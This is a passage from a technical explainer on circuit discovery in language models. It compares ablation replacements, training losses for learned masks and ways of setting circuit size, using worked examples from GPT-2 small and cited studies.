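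The choice of counterfactual similarly affects how many heads a circuit needs. Suppose five heads each add 1 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and nothing else affects this difference. If the counterfactual swaps the two names' roles, each removed head contributes −1 instead, and the circuit needs at least three heads for "Mary" to have the higher logit. If the counterfactual has three unrelated names, each removed head contributes 0, and one head is enough.

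In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that mattered most for language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points when the neurons' values were replaced with counterfactual ones, and by 6.2 points when they were replaced with averages. The paper attributes the larger drop to the counterfactual values pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

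### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information. This false information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can contradict the other components and put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

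The paper's example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier should split its probability evenly between the two labels, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.69 from its original prediction. If the component instead carries its value for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Only the first divergence measures how much the component's information contributed to the prediction.

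Zero, mean and resampled ablation all use a replacement that doesn't depend on the current prompt, so they all delete everything the component knew about it. Li and Janson therefore attribute any difference in loss between them to spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the component's output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\Big].$$

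Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ is a loss such as the KL divergence.

No other input-independent replacement has a lower expected loss, and the proof is short. Any such method draws its replacement from some distribution, which for zero and mean ablation is concentrated on a single value. Because the draw is independent of the prompt, the method's expected loss is the average of $g(a)$ over the draws. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so

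$$\mathbb{E}_a[g(a)] \ge g(a^*).$$

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the prompt.

Suppose a component outputs 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest, and the next component fires whenever it receives more than 0.5. The mean output is 1, a value the component never produces. Replacing the output with this mean makes the next component fire on every prompt, when it should fire on only 10%, so it is wrong on 90%. Resampling is wrong on 18%. A constant 0 is wrong on 10%, and no constant does better. Zero works best here only because it is the component's usual output. If both outputs and the threshold were 5 lower, zero would be as bad as the mean.

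### Training the constants with the gates

The best constants depend on which other parts are present, so to use them, ACDC would have to retrain them for every edge it tests. Attribution patching scores all the edges before it selects a circuit, so it can't fit the constants to that circuit. It can use constants trained beforehand, but these won't be the best ones for the circuit it selects.

A learned mask avoids this difficulty because it already requires training. Li and Janson treat the constants as extra parameters and update them at every step along with the gates, using either hard concrete gates or uniform gradient sampling. Their procedure has these details:

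- Each node has one constant, which all its closed edges share at every token position except the first. (The first position holds a padding token whose output is the same on every prompt.) Closing all of a node's edges is then the same as removing the node. For GPT-2 small this comes to about 19,000 trained numbers.
- The constants start at the components' average outputs and learn more slowly than the gates, at a rate of 0.002 compared with 0.01 to 0.15.
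- A constant receives a gradient only through gates that are exactly 0. A partly open gate mixes the constant with the real output, and the best value for the mixture may be a poor one on its own.
- After the search, Li and Janson train new constants for each finished circuit over 10,000 batches. They do the same for circuits from ACDC and attribution patching, so that the comparison is fair.

### How much the replacement matters on IOI

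Li and Janson removed each of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLPs in turn and measured the KL divergence from the full model on IOI. Their counterfactual prompts replace the names with random ones.

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
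| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, a better constant removes about nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation and two thirds of the loss from mean ablation, even though it still carries no information about the prompt. Counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly the same loss for the median component, but the average loss across components is eight times as high with counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

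The differences also appear in whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Resampling does especially badly on IOI because the prompts follow several templates, so a removed part's output may be replaced with its output for an unrelated word. Resampling has a fairly low loss on the greater-than task, which has a single template.

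Counterfactual pairs also need to line up word for word. In Li and Janson's example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position. A constant that is the same at every position avoids this problem, so they expect optimal ablation to suit ordinary text better.

### The case for zero

Yu and colleagues argue that edges "removed" by counterfactual or mean ablation may still carry plenty of information about the task. For each edge in GPT-2 small, they measured the cosine similarity between the original and replacement values, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. On IOI the average was 0.996 for counterfactual values and 0.943 for means, compared with 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. When they set the edges outside ACDC's IOI circuit to zero, the circuit's accuracy was 51.6%, about the same as guessing.

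However, high similarity doesn't show that the replacement preserves the answer. The vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but if the second coordinate encodes which name is right, replacing one with the other reverses the answer. The accuracy result is also partly due to Yu and colleagues testing ACDC's circuit under a different replacement from the one ACDC used to choose it.

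Replacing a part's output with its value on a counterfactual prompt preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, and Li and Janson are among those who object to it for this reason. Replacing the output with zero removes no more information about the individual prompt than any other constant does, but it also removes the background that is the same on every prompt in the task. This is a reason to use zero when the goal is a circuit that works entirely alone, because any background the circuit relies on is then part of the mechanism and needs explaining. The drawback is that the model never learned to run without that background, so some parts of the circuit may be there only to make up for its absence.

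In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same task loss, although one might expect a stricter test to give larger ones. Drori chose zero ablation for that reason, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, even though it needed about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. The same caution applies to Li and Janson's comparison, because a lower loss at a given circuit size doesn't by itself show that one replacement is better.

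One reason, suggested by a reader of Drori's post, may be that a search that removes many nodes completely can choose a set whose effects cancel out to produce the right answer. The reader proposed ablating only some of the unwanted nodes at a time, chosen at random or by an adversary that tries to raise the loss. A circuit would then have to work regardless of which other nodes were running.

### Searching with one replacement and testing with another

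Mueller and colleagues favour counterfactual values because the model produces them on some input. On their benchmark, circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored better than those found with mean or optimal ablation. For attribution patching on IOI in GPT-2 small, the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants.

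Mueller and colleagues expected this result because the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to evaluate the circuits. They trained their constants separately to save computation, so the result is little evidence about constants trained jointly with a mask. They also tested a network built to contain a known IOI circuit. The score there measures how well a method ranks the true edges above the others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. Counterfactual values therefore had no advantage in this test, though the differences are small and come from one network.

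A single circuit can also look very different under different replacements. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the faithfulness ratio of several IOI circuits in GPT-2 small (1 matches the full model):

| Circuit | Mean | Counterfactual with three different names | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
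| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The Edge Pruning circuits look almost perfect under the counterfactual that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the circuits' size, but under mean ablation their preference for the right name is about 50% stronger than the full model's.

Very sparse circuits may be the most sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, using counterfactual ablation throughout. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python docstrings had zero accuracy, although a third circuit still reached 92%. Sensitivity seemed to increase with the number of edges ablated, and a successful mask ablates nearly all of them.

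The choice of replacement can also change conclusions about the model. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiments, when removed edges carried resampled values, circuits did slightly better on the word-frequency range they came from. This advantage was no longer statistically significant under mean ablation and vanished under zero ablation. By contrast, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual in a protein model that detects repeated segments, and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than it affected the underlying mechanism.

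### Whether the constants help to solve the task

A constant is the same on every prompt, so it can't encode whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". But it can keep later components in a state that suits the task, for example by encoding that a name comes next. The constants contain about 19,000 trained numbers, so they might account for part of the performance attributed to the circuit.

Li and Janson tested trained constants on random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. On IOI, these circuits had an average KL divergence of 2.72 from the full model, compared with 0.18 for a learned circuit. Under mean ablation, the figures were 4.53 and 0.26. Trained constants therefore can't make an arbitrary set of edges do the task. But random circuits involve no search, so the test doesn't rule out that searching for edges and constants together could find edges that do the task only with particular constants.

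Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. IOI fits this argument poorly because GPT-2 small has backup heads for the task.

Another check is whether the circuit repeats the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on about 0.9% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts. With trained constants, the hand-made circuit matched the model on nearly every prompt that the model got right, but it reproduced only 10.0% of the errors and gave the right name on the rest. The circuit and its constants are therefore better at the task than the model they are meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues trained the constants to match the model's predictions, but errors this rare have little influence on the training loss.

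The constants are not the main cause, because the same circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the errors under mean ablation. With the three-name counterfactual it reproduced 40.6%, but it also got about 9% of the model's correct answers wrong. On the docstring task, trained constants brought the hand-made circuit closer to the model than means did, on both right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted all these constants to finished circuits. In joint training, the search can also choose edges to suit the constants, which gives it more room to build a solution that the model doesn't use.

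## Choosing the loss: match the model or solve the task

The loss defines what counts as a successful circuit. A researcher can train a mask so that the circuit reproduces the full model's predictions or so that it gives the correct answers. These goals differ when the model is unsure or wrong.

### Four losses

Let $p$ be the full model's next-token distribution on a prompt and $q$ the circuit's. Write $y$ for the correct answer, $y'$ for the main wrong answer, and $\hat y$ for the token that the full model rates most likely. The four common losses are

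$$\text{KL divergence:}\quad \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

$$\text{cross-entropy on the model's top answer:}\quad -\log q(\hat y)$$

$$\text{cross-entropy on the correct label:}\quad -\log q(y)$$

$$\text{negative logit difference:}\quad -\big[\text{logit}_q(y) - \text{logit}_q(y')\big]$$

The KL divergence is $-\sum_t p(t)\log q(t)$ minus the entropy of $p$. The gates don't affect that entropy, so minimizing the KL divergence also amounts to minimizing a cross-entropy, with the model's whole distribution as the target instead of a single token. The logit difference equals $\log\big(q(y)/q(y')\big)$ and doesn't depend on the other tokens' logits.

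Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.4. One mask yields a circuit that gives "Mary" 0.95, and another yields a circuit that guesses:

| | Probability of "Mary" | Cross-entropy on "Mary" | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Confident circuit | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 2.94 |
| Guessing circuit | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0 |

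The confident circuit's cross-entropy is a tenth of the model's, so a task loss favours it. The KL loss penalizes it heavily because its predictions are more certain than the model's. The guessing circuit can't do the task at all, but its KL divergence is only 0.02. When the model's predictions are uncertain, a circuit can match them closely by guessing, which is another reason to choose a task that the model does well.

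Both single-token losses reward "Mary" on this prompt, because it is the correct answer and also the model's top answer. If the model instead gave "John" a probability of 0.6, the top-answer loss would reward a circuit for choosing "John", while the label loss would still reward it for choosing "Mary". The top-answer loss trains a circuit to match the model's top answers, including its mistakes, but not its confidence.

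At the start of training, when every gate is open, the KL divergence has no gradient but the label loss does. The gradient of the label loss with respect to a token's logit is the circuit's probability for that token minus the target, which is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for "Mary" and 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for "John". The label loss therefore starts to close the gate of any part that raises the logit of "John" relative to "Mary", before the sparsity penalty has any effect.

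### Parts that lower the right answer's score

The IOI circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small includes such parts, called *negative name mover* heads, which make the correct name less likely. Suppose three heads contribute 3, 2.5 and −2 to the logit difference, a removed head contributes nothing, and only the two names have any probability.

| Heads kept | Logit difference | Cross-entropy on the label | KL divergence |
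|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0 |
| The two helpful ones | 5.5 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| The strongest one | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.004 |

Removing the harmful head lowers both the label loss and the sparsity penalty, so training a mask on the task favors dropping the head. The resulting circuit can't explain why the model's logit difference is 3.5 instead of 5.5.

The KL loss discourages removing the harmful head alone. But removing it along with the weaker helpful head raises the loss by only 0.004, because their effects nearly cancel. A strong sparsity penalty would therefore remove both. This may be why Conmy and colleagues had trouble finding negative heads with either objective. ACDC never found them when it optimized the logit difference. With the KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained many heads outside the hand-made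 circuit.

Another problem with maximizing the logit difference is that it has no upper limit. The label loss flattens as the right answer's probability approaches 1, but raising the logit difference from 10 to 15 improves the objective as much as raising it from 0 to 5. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts.

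A task score can also reward the wrong behaviour. For the greater-than task, researchers often use the total probability of the later years minus that of the earlier ones. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that a circuit could do well on this score by always predicting 99, without comparing years. They added a second score that counts only the ten years on either side of the boundary, and used both scores to test circuits they had trained with the KL loss.

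### When the task is the right question

A task loss is appropriate for finding out which parts of a model help with a task, or whether some part can do it. For example, someone who wants to strengthen a behaviour may care little about the parts that hold it back. A task loss is a poor choice for explaining a model's errors, because it trains the mask to remove those errors.

Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid and score them separately. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness ratio of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges. Their two scores are

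$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance from a perfect match, and 0 is best. A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the model does raises the CPR but worsens the CMD.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, masks trained with uniform gradient sampling and a KL loss had a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 0.97. Measuring each edge's effect separately gave a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30. Mueller and colleagues used the same edge scores for both of these last two figures and changed only the way they chose edges. For the CMD, they kept the edges with the largest effects in either direction, which produced circuits that closely matched the model. For the CPR, they kept the edges that helped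 performance most, which produced circuits that, on average, did much better than the model on the task.

They attribute the mask's lower CPR to its loss, which trains it to preserve the model's behaviour rather than to find only helpful parts. Yet KL training doesn't always prevent overshooting. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the same mask method had the highest CPR of any method tested, 1.17, and a CMD of 0.20. Since the circuits' average faithfulness is 0.17 above 1, most of that distance must come from circuits that outperform the model.

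### Matching the logit difference

Another option is to penalize the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, as Caples and colleagues did for autoencoder latents. This removes the reward for overshooting, so recovering 110% of the model's logit difference is no better than recovering 90%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) discusses this percentage. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also treats a faithfulness of 1 as the best value.

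Matching the model did not work well in greedy search. In one early run, Conmy and colleagues saw the circuit's logit difference move between 1.5 and 5.0. When the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, a search that tries to match the model discards helpful components that it would keep if the circuit's were below. The final circuit then depends even more on the order in which components are tested.

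In their 2024 preprint on DiscoGP, Yu and colleagues object to averaging raw logit differences for two reasons. The first is that raw logits don't reflect how people use language models, which convert logits into probabilities. This objection is weak, because the normalization cancels out when one logit is subtracted from another. The second, that outliers can distort the average, is stronger. A circuit that scores −0.1 on nine prompts and 20 on the tenth has a good average, 1.91, even though it prefers the wrong name on nine of the ten prompts.

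### Does KL punish a circuit for unrelated abilities?

In the same preprint, Yu and colleagues argue against computing the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. They say a circuit should preserve only the model's ability to do the task, so penalizing it for losing other abilities is unfair.

The KL divergence can be split to show how much this matters. Let $A$ be the set of candidate answers, such as the two names, and let $p_A$ and $q_A$ be the total probabilities that the model and the circuit give them. Then

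$$D(p\,\|\,q) = D_{\text{in or out}} + p_A\,D_{\text{within }A} + (1-p_A)\,D_{\text{outside }A}.$$

The first term compares $p_A$ with $q_A$. The second compares how the model and the circuit divide their probability among the candidates, and the third does the same for all other tokens. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 0.3, "John" 0.1, "the" 0.5 and "her" 0.1, and the circuit swaps only the last two values. The circuit gives both names the same probabilities as the model does, but its KL divergence is 0.64, all from the third term. If the model had put 95% of its probability on the names, that term would have a weight of only 0.05. The objection is therefore strongest for prompts with many plausible continuations.

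What counts as unrelated is also a matter of judgement. Recognizing that a name should come next may be part of indirect object identification, but a loss that compares only the two names doesn't penalize removing the parts responsible. The whole-vocabulary KL loss would also require a DiscoGP circuit to compute much more than an Edge Pruning circuit. Edge Pruning's counterfactual values already supply the grammar and setting, but DiscoGP uses zeros, so its circuit would have to rebuild both.

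DiscoGP instead trains its masks on the model's top answer. For its factual questions, this is equivalent to training them to solve the task, because Yu and colleagues left out the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Such a mask can't show why the model fails on those prompts. The 2024 preprint still reports a KL divergence for its finished circuits, but only over the candidate answers.

### DiscoGP's completeness loss

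None of these losses asks what the rest of the model can do without the circuit. The original test of completeness does. For every subset $K$ of a circuit $C$, it compares the circuit without $K$ to the full model $M$ without $K$, and the difference

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the task score. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. DiscoGP considers only the case where $K$ is the whole circuit. An empty circuit can't do the task, so the model without the circuit shouldn't be able to do it either.

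To train for this, DiscoGP runs the network a second time with every gate reversed. If $\tilde q$ is the prediction of this remainder and the task has $K_{\text{ans}}$ possible answers, the *completeness loss* is

$$L_{\text{complete}} = -\frac{1}{K_{\text{ans}}}\sum_{k=1}^{K_{\text{ans}}} \log \tilde q(y_k).$$

With two names, the loss has its minimum of 0.69 when the remainder gives each name 0.5. It is 1.52 when the remainder gives one name 0.95 and the other 0.05, whichever name is right. The term therefore pushes the remainder towards chance, not towards the wrong answer. The total loss is

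$$L = L_{\text{top answer}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}.$$

Sparsity favours dropping one of two redundant heads. The completeness loss discourages this, because the network left after removing the circuit could still do the task with the dropped head. However, a circuit can satisfy this loss and still be incomplete. In the toy network, the head's direct route and its route through the MLP share the edge from the embedding to the head. Removing a circuit that contains only the direct route therefore disables the MLP route too. The remaining network performs at chance, even though the circuit lacks the rest of the MLP route.

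The published results don't show how much the completeness loss helps. On IOI, the remainder scored 49.2% for DiscoGP and 50.6% for ACDC, even though ACDC has no such loss and its circuit was itself near chance. Zeroing even a few percent of a model's edges can evidently break the task. The gap is larger on sentences where the model must choose between "herself" and "themselves", with ACDC's remainder getting 67.0% right and DiscoGP's 39.2%. But the methods differ in many other ways, and Yu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include DiscoGP without the completeness loss.

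### Desiderata-based masking

The losses so far are used to find all the parts of a model behind a behaviour. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) wanted to find only the parts responsible for one step of a behaviour. They studied arithmetic with variables in LLaMA-13B, where the model must retrieve the value of $x$ before it can calculate with it.

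Their method, *desiderata-based masking*, describes the wanted parts by what should happen when a researcher changes them. Each training example has an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. The model runs on the original prompt, but the selected components take their activations from the alternate one, and the output should then be the target. There are two kinds of example:

- **Value dependence.** The alternate prompt gives $x$ a different value, and the target is the alternate prompt's answer.
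- **Operation invariance.** The alternate prompt replaces addition with subtraction or the reverse, and the target is the original answer.

Suppose the original prompt sets $x = 52$ and $y = 31$ and asks for $x + y$, which is 83. An alternate prompt with $x = 14$ has the answer 45. Components that fetch $x$ should change the output to 45, but so would components that write the answer. An alternate prompt that asks for $x - y$ distinguishes the two. Components that fetch $x$ carry 52 in both prompts, so the output stays 83. Components that write the answer would change it to 21.

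Davies and colleagues trained gates on all 1,640 attention heads and MLPs, changing their outputs only at the last token. The loss used the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, raising it for value dependence and lowering it for operation invariance. Training alternated between the two goals on a total of 90 examples. They then trained another mask on value dependence alone. Both masks selected ten components, and these were the results on new examples, scored by the first digit of the answer:

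| Goals in the loss | Value dependence | Operation invariance | Value dependence, multiplication | Operation invariance, addition and multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No components changed | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Value dependence only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Both | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

The mask trained on one goal naturally does badly on the goal left out of its training. The last two columns give stronger evidence, because neither mask was trained on multiplication, and the components found with both goals still behaved as intended. The two masks also selected different components, with only one in common. With both goals, the mask selected nine heads in the middle layers and one MLP. With value dependence alone, it selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which probably write the finished answer.

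Later researchers have used the method to sort components by the information they carry. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studies prompts that list the object in each box and end with a question about one box. It trains separate masks for components that carry the object itself, the label of the box in question, and the object's position. Replacing the object components' outputs with those from another prompt makes the model name an object from that prompt, even one that isn't in the original. Doing the same with the label components makes it name the object in a different box in the original prompt.

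Mueller and colleagues use desiderata-based masks to select parts of a hidden state. On school science questions in Gemma-2 2B, a mask over ordinary dimensions controlled the answer as intended in 99% of cases at the best layer, and the answer's position in 80%. With autoencoder latents, the figures were 89% and 70%. The method depends on the right hypothesis, since the mask can separate only steps that the examples distinguish.

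### Experiments that change only the objective

The variable-binding experiment isolates the effect of adding a goal. The most direct comparison of copying the model with solving the task comes from Conmy and colleagues. They adapted subnetwork probing to circuits by gating components and using counterfactual replacements, and trained it with either the KL divergence or the task's usual score. They scored how well each version separated the edges of a hand-made circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance.

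| Task | Masks, KL loss | Masks, task score | ACDC, KL loss | ACDC, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Greater-than | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Docstrings | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.982 | 0.972 |

For masks, the choice of loss mattered only on IOI, where KL did better. ACDC was much more sensitive to this choice. KL's advantage also depends on what replaces the removed parts. When they were set to zero, masks trained with KL still scored higher on IOI (0.486, against 0.393 with the task score) but lower on greater-than (0.163, against 0.639).

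Conmy and colleagues recommend KL as the least flawed option they tried, partly because it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because the hand-made circuits may be incomplete or include unnecessary edges, and agreement with them doesn't measure how well a circuit copies the model. Neither this experiment nor the one on variable binding includes cross-entropy on the model's top answer. DiscoGP uses that loss, but its comparisons with KL-trained masks also change what gets a gate.

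The choice of loss therefore depends mainly on the question:

| Loss | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL, whole vocabulary | Which parts reproduce the model's predictions, including its doubts? | Includes differences unrelated to the task |
| KL, candidate answers only | Which parts reproduce the model's choice among the candidates? | Ignores how the model narrows the choice to them |
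| Cross-entropy on the model's top answer | Which parts reach the model's decision, right or wrong? | Rewards more confidence than the model has |
| Cross-entropy on the correct label | Which parts can solve the task? | Removes parts that cause errors or doubt |
| Logit difference, maximized | Which parts favour the right answer over a particular wrong one? | Has no upper limit |
| Logit difference, matched to the model's | Which parts reproduce the strength of that preference? | Lets helpful and harmful parts cancel out |
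| Completeness loss, added to another loss | Which parts must go before the model fails? | One shared early part may be enough |
| Desiderata | Which parts carry a particular piece of information? | Needs a hypothesis in advance |

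## Setting the size of the circuit

None of these losses limits how many parts stay on. A researcher can limit the number by adding a penalty for each open gate, setting a target sparsity, or setting a target performance and searching for the smallest circuit that meets it.

### A price for each open gate

The simplest method adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to the loss for every open gate. In Li and Janson's interpretation, an edge belongs in the circuit if removing it would raise the loss by more than $\lambda$. ACDC's threshold balances loss against circuit size in the same way, but it usually has to be higher than $\lambda$ to give a circuit of the same size.

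A circuit with few edges can still be spread over many nodes. Li and Janson therefore charge more for an edge when its two nodes have few other open edges. If the circuit keeps shares $r_A$ and $r_B$ of the two nodes' edges, the edge costs

$$\lambda\big[1 + \gamma\,\text{sech}^2(2r_A) + \gamma\,\text{sech}^2(2r_B)\big].$$

The function $\text{sech}^2(2r)$ falls from 1 at $r = 0$ to 0.07 at $r = 1$. With their usual $\gamma = 0.5$, the penalty is almost $2\lambda$ for an edge between two nearly empty nodes and $1.07\lambda$ for an edge between two nodes that keep all their edges. This helps remove nodes that have only a few edges left.

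With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per edge, the size of the resulting circuit is hard to predict, and some sizes may be unreachable. Suppose the best circuits with 100, 200 and 400 edges have KL divergences of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The 100-edge circuit has a lower total loss than the 200-edge one whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.001, and the 400-edge circuit has a lower total loss than the 200-edge one whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.0015, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the 200-edge circuit the best. As $\lambda$ rises past 0.00133, the optimum jumps from 400 edges to 100.

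Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, saw a similar jump when they trained an image classifier with hard concrete gates. As they raised the penalty weight over several orders of magnitude, the share of open gates stayed above 80%, then suddenly dropped below 40%. They were training the network's weights as well as the gates, so a circuit search, which trains only the gates, may behave less erratically. Finding the right penalty weight can still take many runs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a search for a network with half its parameters active. It took two full training runs to bracket the target and five more to get within one percentage point of it.

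Subnetwork probing uses a scheduled weight instead. If $T$ is the length of training, the schedule of Cao and colleagues is

$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T/4 \\ \lambda_{\max}\,(2t/T - 1/2) & T/4 \le t \le 3T/4 \\ \lambda_{\max} & t > 3T/4. \end{cases}$$

Training ran for 30 epochs, so the penalty was absent for the first seven and a half. The output layer starts out untrained in this method, so early gradients are probably a poor guide to which weights matter. Delaying the penalty gives the layer time to learn before gates begin to close.

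The schedule still requires a choice of $\lambda_{\max}$. To find out where BERT performs each task, Cao and colleagues tried 1, 5, 25 and 125, and took the largest value that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning. Their published accuracies imply a value of 25 for tagging and parsing but 5 for named entity recognition, so a weight that suits one task can be too large for another.

### A target for sparsity

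Edge Pruning sets a target $t$ for the sparsity $s$ and adds this term to the loss:

$$L_s = \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it. While the circuit is too large, the multipliers grow and increase the pressure to close gates.

Take a target of 0.98 and a current sparsity of 0.90. The gap is 0.08 and its square is 0.0064. If $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the term is

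$$2 \times 0.08 + 10 \times 0.0064 = 0.224.$$

Its slope with respect to $s$ is $-\lambda_1 - 2\lambda_2(t-s) = -3.6$. Divided among the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this is a penalty of about 0.00011 per edge. The penalty per edge adjusts during training as the multipliers are updated. Their gradients are the gap $t-s$ and its square, so one step of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.8 would raise $\lambda_1$ by 0.064 and $\lambda_2$ by 0.005. Edge Pruning uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients, so its actual steps differ.

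The squared part of the term can produce circuit sizes that no fixed penalty can. In the example with three circuits, the 200-edge circuit scores only 0.034 worse than the other two under a fixed penalty of 0.00133, and a large enough squared penalty for missing the target outweighs that difference. But the gradient of the squared part shrinks as the sparsity approaches the target. If the task loss rises with sparsity at a slope of 0.4, then with $\lambda_2 = 10$ the two gradients balance at a gap of 0.02, and the sparsity stays that far below the target. The linear part still has a gradient when the gap is zero. Bhaskar and colleagues include it to prevent this lag, even if it takes the sparsity past the target.

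They also raise the target sparsity linearly from 0. If it rises to 0.98 over 2,500 steps, it is 0.49 after 1,250 steps. Gates then close gradually while the others adjust. A target of 0.98 from the first step would create a large gap between the target and actual sparsity, which would drive up the multipliers before the task loss had separated the edges that matter from those that don't.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that runs usually end slightly below the target, and they recommend setting the target above 1 to reach high sparsity. They used values up to 1.1 for GPT-2 small and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B. A mask can't remove more than 100% of the edges, so it never reaches a final target of 1.1, and the multipliers keep growing. The rising target passes 1 at about step 2,270 of 3,000. From then on, the term works as a penalty that increases until training stops, and the circuit's final size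 depends on the number of steps and the learning rates.

The node gates can also move the final size away from the target, because an edge is open only if its node gate is open too. If 10% of the edge gates are open and the node gates close half of those edges, the actual sparsity is 95%. For GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues used a few pilot runs to choose separate node targets of about 0.7.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues use a single linear multiplier and consistently hit their targets across a wide range of sizes. *ConSA* (2026), a study of sparse attention, uses the same two-part term as Edge Pruning with a target of 50%. The term oscillated at first because the multipliers and the gates worked against each other, but it came close to zero within 1,000 steps. But 50% is a much milder target than the 98% or more that is common for circuits.

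A multiplier can also overshoot, because it accumulates past violations. If the gap averages 0.05 for 100 steps and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.1, the multiplier reaches 0.5. If the circuit then becomes 0.01 sparser than required, the multiplier falls by only 0.001 per step, so it takes 500 steps to return to zero and closes more gates in the meantime. Gallego-Posada and colleagues avoid this by resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the network meets the target.

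A target doesn't remove all the tuning either. Ramirez and colleagues report a classification task where the multiplier method met its constraint at learning rates spanning orders of magnitude, while no fixed penalty on the same grid did. But Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to prune too little or too much from a small transformer compiled to reverse lists, until they lengthened the run to 6,000 steps and raised the target over the first 5,900.

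Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only where a requirement is non-negotiable, such as a memory limit. Circuit size is rarely such a requirement, since nobody knows beforehand how many edges a behaviour needs. With a fixed penalty per edge, every edge must at least meet the same standard. A sparsity target is most useful for comparing methods or prompts at equal circuit size.

### A target for performance

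The third option is to fix how well the circuit must perform the task and minimize its size, as Gao and colleagues did with a task loss of 0.15. This suits comparisons between models, because a difference in circuit size then can't come from a difference in performance.

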